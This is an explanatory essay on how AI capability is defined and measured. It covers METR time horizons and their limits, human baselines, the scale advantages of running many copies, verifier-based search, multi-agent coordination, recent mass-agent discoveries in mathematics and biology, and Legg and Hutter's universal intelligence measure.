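Human completion time can place very weak and very strong models on one scale. Most benchmarks are too hard for one generation of models and too easy for another, and scores on different benchmarks can't be compared. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes using human time to put three benchmarks on a common scale, from tasks of one second to tasks on which experts need a whole day to make progress. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that horizons on that scale rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first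 ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

*The latest AI scaling graph* praises METR's care with its tasks but rejects the time humans take as a measure of their difficulty. One task, writing code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A task can take that long because each step is hard or because it has many easy steps, and these two kinds of task may differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

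METR's own data partly support the objection. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So human time roughly predicts how often a model will succeed over many tasks, but is much less useful for predicting whether it will succeed at any one of them. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* adds that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that unusually hard tasks would lower a model's horizon more than unusually easy ones would raise it.

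### Tasks too long to time

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

The upper end of that interval was more than twice the length of METR's longest task. METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and estimates that the limited selection of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Recent models' horizons are also more sensitive to how the curves are fitted. When METR corrected a mistake in the fitting, they fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

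The human times are least reliable for the long tasks needed to measure the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At 80% reliability, where METR had more suitable tasks, the horizon of Mythos Preview was about four hours.

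Timing people on longer tasks is possible but expensive. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that each take a month, with three professionals attempting each one for 160 hours at $100 an hour. The timing would cost $1.44 million, and METR would have to pay for failed attempts even though it uses only the times of successful ones. People also usually divide a year's work among a team, so the number of hours depends on the team's size and how well its members work together. And there is no human time for a mathematical problem that nobody has solved.

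METR's next update came on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones, along with work that calls for judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR could include such work without timing people, but people then have to judge the quality of the answers.

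METR also excludes some tasks that would take a person a very long time. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. This is sensible if the aim is to measure difficulty, but a system gets no extra credit for solving all thousand in a few hours.

### Which human?

"Human level" could refer to an average person, an expert, the best person alive, a group working together, such as a company, or everyone's combined abilities. Each is a legitimate comparison, and a system can pass one and fail another. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the combined abilities of all well-educated people, which they regard as superhuman.

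METR's comparison group consists of professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project, as a newly hired contractor would, so METR thinks their times are probably longer than an expert in the job would need. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the group is also very small and biased.

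According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an expert in the exact field can be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer, so the same task could count as ten hours or one. The essay also reports that, on work AI companies gave their own models, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Even if the choice of human explained a factor of ten, a factor of three or four would remain, presumably because real work is messier than a test.

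People also fail at long tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate may be an unfair standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon depends heavily on how well the testers perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports the result in its title, which is equivalent to more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The success curves for the model and the humans are nearly parallel, so a small change in either one greatly shifts the point where they cross.

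### A human with which tools?

People do better at arithmetic with a calculator than without one, so a human baseline depends on which tools people are allowed to use. The right tools depend on what the test is for, though it seems fair to give people the same tools as the AI system, as Burnell and colleagues would. A test of what someone remembers about the French Revolution doesn't work if the people or machines taking it can search the internet. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, Morris and colleagues suggest comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving.

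The difficulty becomes more serious when the tools include AI. If a person may use the system being tested, they can hand in its answer. However capable the system becomes, it can then be clearly better than a "human with tools" only where people change its answers for the worse. If the person may use only last year's AI, the standard rises every year, and a system that reached human level in 2025 might fall below it in 2026 without having changed.

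Time horizons have the same problem. A programming task that took eight hours in 2020 might take one hour with a good AI assistant, so horizons would shrink if METR timed people again with such tools. METR could limit people to the tools of some past year, but then its unit would be an hour of work by a kind of programmer who is becoming rare.

Human test performance changes over time even without tools. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through much of the twentieth century, a pattern called the Flynn effect, and test publishers had to recalibrate their tests to keep the average at 100. A "well-educated adult" of 1925 would set a different standard from one of 2025, especially for general knowledge. A definition can account for these changes by specifying a population, a date and a list of permitted tools. That would make it exact, but it would be hard to justify why human performance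 on that particular date should be the threshold for AGI.

### Do human abilities fit machines?

Factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ, so it cannot detect an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, however important that ability is. A list of factors drawn from human test scores may therefore omit something that people take for granted and a machine lacks.

A test designed for people can also fail to measure the same ability in a machine. Psychologists ask people to repeat a string of digits because the result helps predict how well they do on other working-memory tasks. A simple program can repeat a million digits and do nothing else. Morris and colleagues warn that researchers must check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them as benchmarks.

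Abilities may divide up differently in machines than in people. People who store memories well also tend to retrieve them well, so psychologists could treat storage and retrieval as one ability. GPT-5 could retrieve a huge amount of knowledge from its training but scored zero for storage. Burnell and colleagues expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and expect machines to have abilities that people lack. Some AI systems already perceive distances with lasers, and language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, but abilities that no human has cannot raise a score that stops at human level.

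### The case for a human standard

Hendrycks and colleagues start from humans because people are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, although some researchers doubt that human intelligence is truly general. Anyone who proposes a list of tasks without reference to people has to explain why success at those tasks amounts to intelligence, and that may be harder than choosing which people to compare machines with.

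Human tests are also good for finding weaknesses. To show that a system falls short of a given level, Morris and colleagues need only find things that people can typically do and the system can't. GPT-5's zero for memory storage was a useful discovery, even if one doubts its overall score of 57%. Passing the tests is weaker evidence of capability, since a system could pass them all and still lack an ability that nobody thought to test.

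A human scale is also easier to understand. A minister who has never heard of a benchmark knows what a day's work is, and may learn more from a time horizon of eight hours than from a score of 62.7%. But familiar units are easy to misread. METR explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job, because the tasks in its tests are mostly about software, need little background knowledge and have clear criteria for success.

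Perhaps the fair human standard is lower than the ones described so far. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI systems may already meet it. No person is good at everything or free from error, so it would be odd to require a machine to be both before calling it generally intelligent. This is a strong argument against requiring a machine to match the median expert in every field.

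It is less clear that this argument answers Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask only for abilities that well-educated people frequently have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies their standard to the systems they tested in 2025 and finds that none passes, because a system has to match people across the whole profile of abilities. But some people would fail too. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He still did well on intelligence tests, and nobody concluded that he had stopped being generally intelligent. He also needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

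A system can be as generally intelligent as some people and still not be good enough to hire. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

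## What does comparison with a person leave out about computing at scale?

Definitions based on jobs or tests usually compare one AI system with one person. But whoever controls an AI system can run thousands of copies at once, day and night, for as long as they can pay for the computing. Suppose two models match a lawyer on every test, but one costs a thousand times as much to run as the other. Under a human-benchmark definition, they are equally capable. Yet a government ministry that wanted to check every contract it had ever signed might be able to afford to do so only with the cheaper model.

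Critics of human comparisons argue that a definition that scores one system against one person ignores speed, exact copying, memory, shared experience and large-scale search. All of these grow as computers become faster and more plentiful, while people change little, so the comparison becomes less informative every year.

Möller argues in a short post on the forum LessWrong that if AGI must match people at everything, a system that only just met the definition would be superhuman overall. Language models already know more about most topics than any one person does, but they are worse than people at strategic planning. By the time a system's weakest ability reaches human level, its other abilities will be far above it.

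### Six advantages of digital systems

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), lists six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones. Each advantage grows with more or faster computers.

Two of the things that comparison with a person leaves out are how fast a system takes in information and how fast it processes it. A language model can take in several books in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for one book of 100,000 words. Processing can also speed up, either because a faster computer finishes the same chain of steps sooner or because more computers follow many lines of thought at once. Some tests measure speed, but Hendrycks and colleagues give it at most 10 points, so a system a thousand times as fast as a person scores no higher than one that only matches a person's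 speed.

Digital memory can also be far larger than a person's. A person checking whether clause 3 of a long contract contradicts clause 212 has to turn back and forth, while a model can hold the whole contract in working memory. Models have memorised large parts of the internet, though some, like GPT-5, could not store new memories.

Genewein and colleagues call the fourth advantage substrate independence. An ageing surgeon can't transfer thirty years of experience to a younger body, but an AI system is a program and can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.

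The fifth is exact copying. Training a radiologist takes more than a decade, and training a second one takes just as long. Once an AI system has learned to read X-rays, its owner can copy it, with everything it has learned, and pay only for the computers that run the copy. A hospital could start 500 copies after a train crash and stop them the next morning without losing anything they had learned.

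Digital systems can share experience directly. If one driverless car skids on an icy bridge, the whole fleet can train on the recording. Identical copies of a system can also pool the numerical adjustments each makes while learning. But a system that learns to act from records of others' behavior may not be able to tell what caused their decisions.

Biology also has advantages. Brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, since they don't have to do everything with digital arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can communicate only slowly. A machine without this bottleneck might never need to develop such models.

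The digital advantages matter more when there is more computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For each copy of today's systems running now, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people alive. The estimate is uncertain, and future models may need much more computation per copy, but even a 10-million-fold increase, a thousandth of that growth, would make it odd to compare one system with one person.

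### Searching with a verifier

Imagine a system that solves a certain kind of problem once in every 1,000 tries. Beside an expert who solves half of these problems, it looks useless. But suppose there is also a verifier, which is a procedure that reliably tells whether a proposed answer is correct. A combination lock is a verifier, since it opens for the right number and for no other. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

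$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{10000}$, or about 99.995%. The system matches the expert's success rate after 693 tries. If it stops as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, it needs about 1,000 tries on average, which costs about $100 at 10 cents a try.

Researchers call this probability pass@k, where $k$ is the number of tries. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the measure was introduced with HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Programming suits the method because a computer can test each proposed program by running it.

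*VerilogMonkey* (2025) tried this on Verilog, a language engineers use to design computer chips. Models without extra training generated hundreds of answers to each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any answer passed the tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved by about 24% on one benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by about the same on another. These gains were enough to beat models built for step-by-step reasoning and other specialised methods.

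The improvement slowed, however. Success after $n$ tries rose roughly with $\log \log n$, so going from 10 tries to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The next improvement of the same size would require going to 100 million tries.

Mass search also needs some skill. When $np$ is small, the chance of success is about $np$, so making the model ten times as likely to succeed on each try helps as much as making ten times as many tries. If $p$ is one in a trillion, 10,000 tries raise the chance to only one in 100 million. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess. Chess engines became strong because programmers found ways to ignore most moves, and faster computers then let the engines search the rest more deeply.

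### Without a reliable verifier

For many important questions, we can't check an answer as easily as we can try a combination on a lock. A company that asks for 10,000 business plans may get ten excellent ones and never identify them.

Even a fairly good verifier can fail when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

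$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)f}$$

If 0.1% of a model's answers are right ($p = 0.001$), and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones ($f = 0.01$), an accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being right. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier accepts ten right ones and about 100 wrong ones. Generating more answers doesn't raise that chance, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers grow in the same proportion. To be 99% sure of an accepted answer, the user needs a verifier that accepts only about one in 100,000 wrong answers.

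Verifiers for ordinary work are nowhere near that good. For example, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge of freelance projects was much too lenient with GPT-5.5. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring a verifier's errors again whenever the model producing the answers changes, and warns against assuming that a majority vote among AI judges will converge on the truth.

When there is no verifier, people often ask the model many times and take its most frequent answer. This works if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, a large vote will almost always be right. But if the model makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, the vote will almost always pick that mistake. If a system is right only once in 1,000 tries, a vote will usually miss the right answer, so the system depends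 completely on a verifier.

### Copies with the same blind spots

An average success rate may not show whether repeated attempts will help. Suppose two systems each attempt 1,000 problems, and both succeed on one try in 1,000 overall. The first has a one-in-1,000 chance on every problem, so with 10,000 tries per problem and a perfect verifier, it solves nearly all of them. The second always solves the same problem and never solves the other 999, so it still solves only one with the extra tries.

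*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives each problem its own success probability and assumes that tries are independent only within a problem. This is a reasonable way to model random sampling from one AI system, but it does not establish how many problems have a success probability of zero, or one so low that success would take an impractical number of tries.

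Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Predicts 4 Ways AI Will Advance Scientific Discovery* describes a biology benchmark, BioMysteryBench, on which repeated attempts seem to help much more on some problems than on others. On problems that people could solve, three models nearly always succeeded either every time or never, so a second try rarely helped. On harder problems, their results varied much more between attempts. If that pattern is common, repeated sampling will help most on problems at the edge of what a model can do, and those may be the ones people care about most.

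The game of Go provides an example of a shared blind spot. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, by slowly surrounding its stones in a large loop. A human opponent would have noticed the danger. A committee of 10,000 copies of that version of KataGo would probably have missed it too, whereas 10,000 human players have had different teachers and make different mistakes. Another program first found the weakness through mass search, by playing more than a million games against KataGo.

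### Steps that have to wait

Some work can't be divided, however many workers are available. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how strongly this limits the gain from using many processors. If a share $s$ of a job must run in sequence and $n$ workers divide the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/n}$$

If 5% of the job is sequential, 100 workers can do it about 17 times as fast as one worker. Using 10,000 workers raises that only to just under 20 times, and no number of workers can reach 20.

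The sequential part of a project is often physical. Suppose a biology project needs 12 weeks of searching databases and then 40 weeks of experiments. If AI agents do the search in a day, the project takes only 23% less time, because the cells in the experiments still grow at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues list such waiting as a fundamental limit on any intelligence, along with the speed of light, imprecise measurement and problems that no computer can solve.

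Amdahl's law is less of a constraint when the sequential steps consist of thinking. If each of 1,000 deductions depends on the one before, they can't be shared among 1,000 workers, but a computer that runs ten times as fast finishes them in a tenth of the time.

### The cost of coordination

Workers who divide a job also have to talk to each other. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Part of the reason is that $n$ people form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each of which may need to communicate. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form almost 50 million.

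AI agents have a similar problem. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that results per unit of text processed do not scale in proportion to the number of agents, and that a fixed structure can limit communication overhead. The proposed structure is modelled on the "surgical team", in which one person does the central work and specialists assist. Brooks credits this idea to his colleague Harlan Mills in his book.

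*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. The teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computation. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in a game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

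The way the tasks divide may explain the difference. One agent can look up a company's debts while another studies its competitors. In the planning task, each step depends on the earlier ones, and an agent that took no part in them has only what the other agents put in their messages. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their work, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked it first.

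These results count against the view that more agents are always better. They count less against the scale objection, because Kim and colleagues held total computation fixed, so a team of five shared the same amount that a single agent had to itself. The experiment shows when dividing a fixed amount of computation helps, but critics of human comparisons are mostly interested in what happens when the total is a thousand times as large.

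### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents working at once on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million since 2000 for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

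That is up to 880,000 agent-hours. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's time, but a person would need 440 years to work that many hours full-time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly 100 billion words. A person reading full-time would need more than 3,000 years to read them. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

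The method avoided several of the difficulties described above. Mathematical proofs can be verified very reliably with Lean, a program that checks every step, and another OpenAI model needed only 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that Lean could check. To reduce the risk of shared blind spots, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later collected the most useful ideas from each and passed them on. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests that they worked alone most of the time.

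It is hard to tell how much of the success came from scale. OpenAI's researchers used an unreleased model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra and replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. They also gave the agents a head start from earlier work, in which nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that these can break down even without an outside force. That work took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI did not report what 100 agents, or one agent with the same budget, would have achieved on Navier–Stokes.

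The credit is disputed because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had already solved a related problem, the Euler equations with an outside force, and Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that rumours of their work prompted OpenAI's attempt. OpenAI denies seeing the work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

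No comparison with one mathematician describes this result well, which matters for defining capability. Ten thousand agents given 88 hours settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for about 90 years, though a single agent given an hour might have looked worse than a good graduate student.

### A search through 200,000 enzymes

Later that month Anthropic announced that its researchers had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed that the DNA next to a known enzyme contained a long series of evenly spaced repeats. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial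 system behind modern gene editing.

Anthropic says that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, whereas 950 agents running for 21 hours could use up to 19,950 agent-hours. The agents may therefore have been about 40 times less efficient than the scientist, but they finished in less than a day. A test comparing one agent with one scientist would not have shown the speed gained by running many agents at once.

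There was no equivalent of Lean to check the agent's report, however, so Anthropic's biologists had to review it and do experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports only early results, and nobody yet knew what the system did. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and gaining useful knowledge. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the agents are good at quickly following very many unproductive paths if experts direct them.

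Credit is disputed here too. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had studied the same system for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. Mestre thinks a more likely explanation is that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the case is still good evidence for fast mass search, but weaker evidence that the agents had judgement of their own.

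### Large effects without human-level ability

A system can be much worse than people at some things and still have large effects. KataGo beat professionals even though it failed to recognize a loop of stones, because it was much better at everything else that usually decides a game. Early chess computers probably judged positions less well than the grandmasters they beat, but made up for it by calculating far more moves.

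The same substitution may be possible elsewhere. Good scientists save time by sensing which ideas are worth testing. A system without that sense could instead test every idea, if the tests are cheap and reliable. A program that misses every joke and misunderstands one sentence in ten is a poor listener, but a government that used it to transcribe every phone call in the country would have a power that no secret police relying on human listeners has had.

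A lower price can also make up for lower quality. *Humanitas ex machina* describes a hypothetical AI accountant that is 80% as good as a human one and costs 99% less. Whether it is a worthy replacement depends on what the missing 20% is. It can be one if it only fails to give clients tactful warnings about overspending, but not if it invents income.

Under Amdahl's law, AI can speed up a project greatly even when the work left to people limits the gain. If AI does 90% of a research project 100 times as fast as before, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes about nine times as fast. A laboratory using that AI could finish a decade's work in little more than a year, but the AI would fail any definition that required it to do every part of a researcher's job.

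An AI system that matches people at everything may still not have dramatic effects. A single system that did research exactly as well as a human colleague, and cost as much, would speed up a field no more than one additional recruit. Any dramatic effect would have to come from something else, such as copying the system a million times or running it much faster. People worried about sudden changes in science, or about cyberattacks, therefore have good reason to watch for the particular abilities that would cause them. Reaching "human level" may be too late a warning for some of these abilities and too early for others.

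### Comparing machines with organisations

Defenders of human comparisons can reasonably reply that people also work in large numbers, so if one person is too small a standard for 10,000 agents, the agents can be compared with a company or a whole scientific field. Genewein and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define artificial superintelligence (ASI). They reserve "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, on virtually all tasks that matter to people. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

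This standard answers much of the objection. A large organisation has many workers and a lot of memory and time, so the test no longer underrates a machine by allowing it only one copy. The definition also limits the experts to the technology and knowledge available in 2010, because otherwise they might build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

The definition is also extremely demanding. If 20,000 experts each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, the standard is 400 million hours of expert work on each problem. OpenAI's agents used at most 880,000 agent-hours on Navier–Stokes, about 0.2% of that. They arguably outperformed a human field on this one problem, because mathematicians had worked on it for decades without settling it, though never as a coordinated team of 20,000. Meeting the definition would take similar successes in law, engineering, medicine and nearly every other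 field.

Nobody can run the comparison. At $100 an hour, 20,000 experts would cost $40 billion over ten years, for one problem. The human result therefore has to be imagined, and two careful people could imagine it differently. One might think that 20,000 biologists with 2010 equipment would have cured a certain cancer by 2020, while the other might think the biologists would still disagree about its cause. History offers some evidence, but real organisations rarely put so many people on one question and are seldom as well coordinated as the definition requires.

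Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that avoids the imaginary experts, under which a system would be superintelligent if it did as well alone as with a large group of people. This is easier to test, at least in principle, because one can add people to a project and see whether the results improve. They rejected it partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people working with AI might keep contributing for a long time. They also worried that readers would conclude that people were obsolete, when someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

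An organisation is also a strange model for a collection of copies. A chief executive can't talk to 20,000 employees individually, so companies have layers of managers, and information gets lost between the layers. An AI system in charge of 20,000 copies might communicate with all of them directly. But human organisations benefit from employees who know different things. Genewein and colleagues think that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and consider it an open question whether near-identical agents can gain much from specialising. A group of agents could therefore be better than a company at searching 200,000 enzymes but worse at designing an aircraft, so comparing the group with a company would describe its abilities no better than comparing a single agent with a person.

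Comparing a machine with many people instead of one also raises the question of what counts as one machine. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single ASI could consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast, human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy improved. The same model could then be an AGI on a small company's computers and an ASI in a large data centre. A regulator classifying the model before release would need to know how many copies its owners would run, how fast, and for how long.

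## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically over all tasks?

A definition that doesn't mention people need not choose one person, a company or a scientific field as its standard. The best-known attempt at such a definition is an equation in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. They reduced these to one sentence, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

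Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute intelligence score that could apply to a fly, a person or a chess computer. An IQ score is relative, since it shows how someone compares with a human population. Comparing machines with a population of machines instead would give a shifting baseline, because that population would change every year.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but this goal can cover many different tasks because what earns reward can change. A dog trainer can likewise teach many tricks by changing what earns a biscuit.

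Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head wins only 18% of the rounds, while guessing two wins 81%. An intelligent player would notice that heads come up more often and switch to guessing two.

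If $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is the environment and $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$, the agent's value in that environment is the total reward it can expect:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The limit of 1 lets Legg and Hutter avoid choosing how much later rewards should count. That choice can determine which agent is better. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so how each environment spreads its limited reward over time determines how much an agent gains by being patient.

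### Why simple environments count for more

The measure includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. These environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the $k$th number seems to be $2k$. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as the right answer, so they already reward people for preferring simple explanations.

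Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have very high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results would reproduce them. The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language.

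If $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $E$ is the set of all the environments, the universal intelligence of agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

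An environment can be complex without being difficult. If an environment simulated the world's weather in detail but gave the agent the full reward whatever it did, it would be very complex and very easy.

Nobody knows how well a person would score. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might score higher. The equation also doesn't specify what score would count as AGI. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, treat the score as a continuous scale but still describe AGI by comparing it with the median person.

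### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already worked out which agent would score highest, and called it AIXI. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a possible description of its world, each with a prior probability of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that fit the observation better become more likely. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It doesn't need a separate rule for curiosity, because it will try an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later.

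AIXI gets the highest weighted average score because its beliefs use the same weights as the measure. Other agents can still do better in some environments.

Neither AIXI nor the score can be computed. To find the complexity of an object, one would have to show that no program shorter than the best one found produces it. However long one waited, some of the shorter programs would still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. Finding a 500-bit program that produces the object shows that its complexity is at most 500 bits, but a shorter program may exist.

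Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If they defined "random" as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed.

The resources an agent uses don't affect its score either. The environment waits for the agent's reply, so an agent that takes a second per move and one that takes a century can have the same score. Legg and Hutter say that including resource limits in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. A gigantic table of prepared answers would also count as intelligent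 if it worked in enough environments.

The measure partly answers the objection that human comparisons ignore scale, because its scores are not capped at human level and 10,000 copies working together can count as one agent. But speed and low cost do not raise the score, although they were two of the main advantages that critics wanted to include. Definitions based on efficiency take the opposite approach.

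### Changing the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change which agent is more intelligent. For example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while agent B does the reverse.

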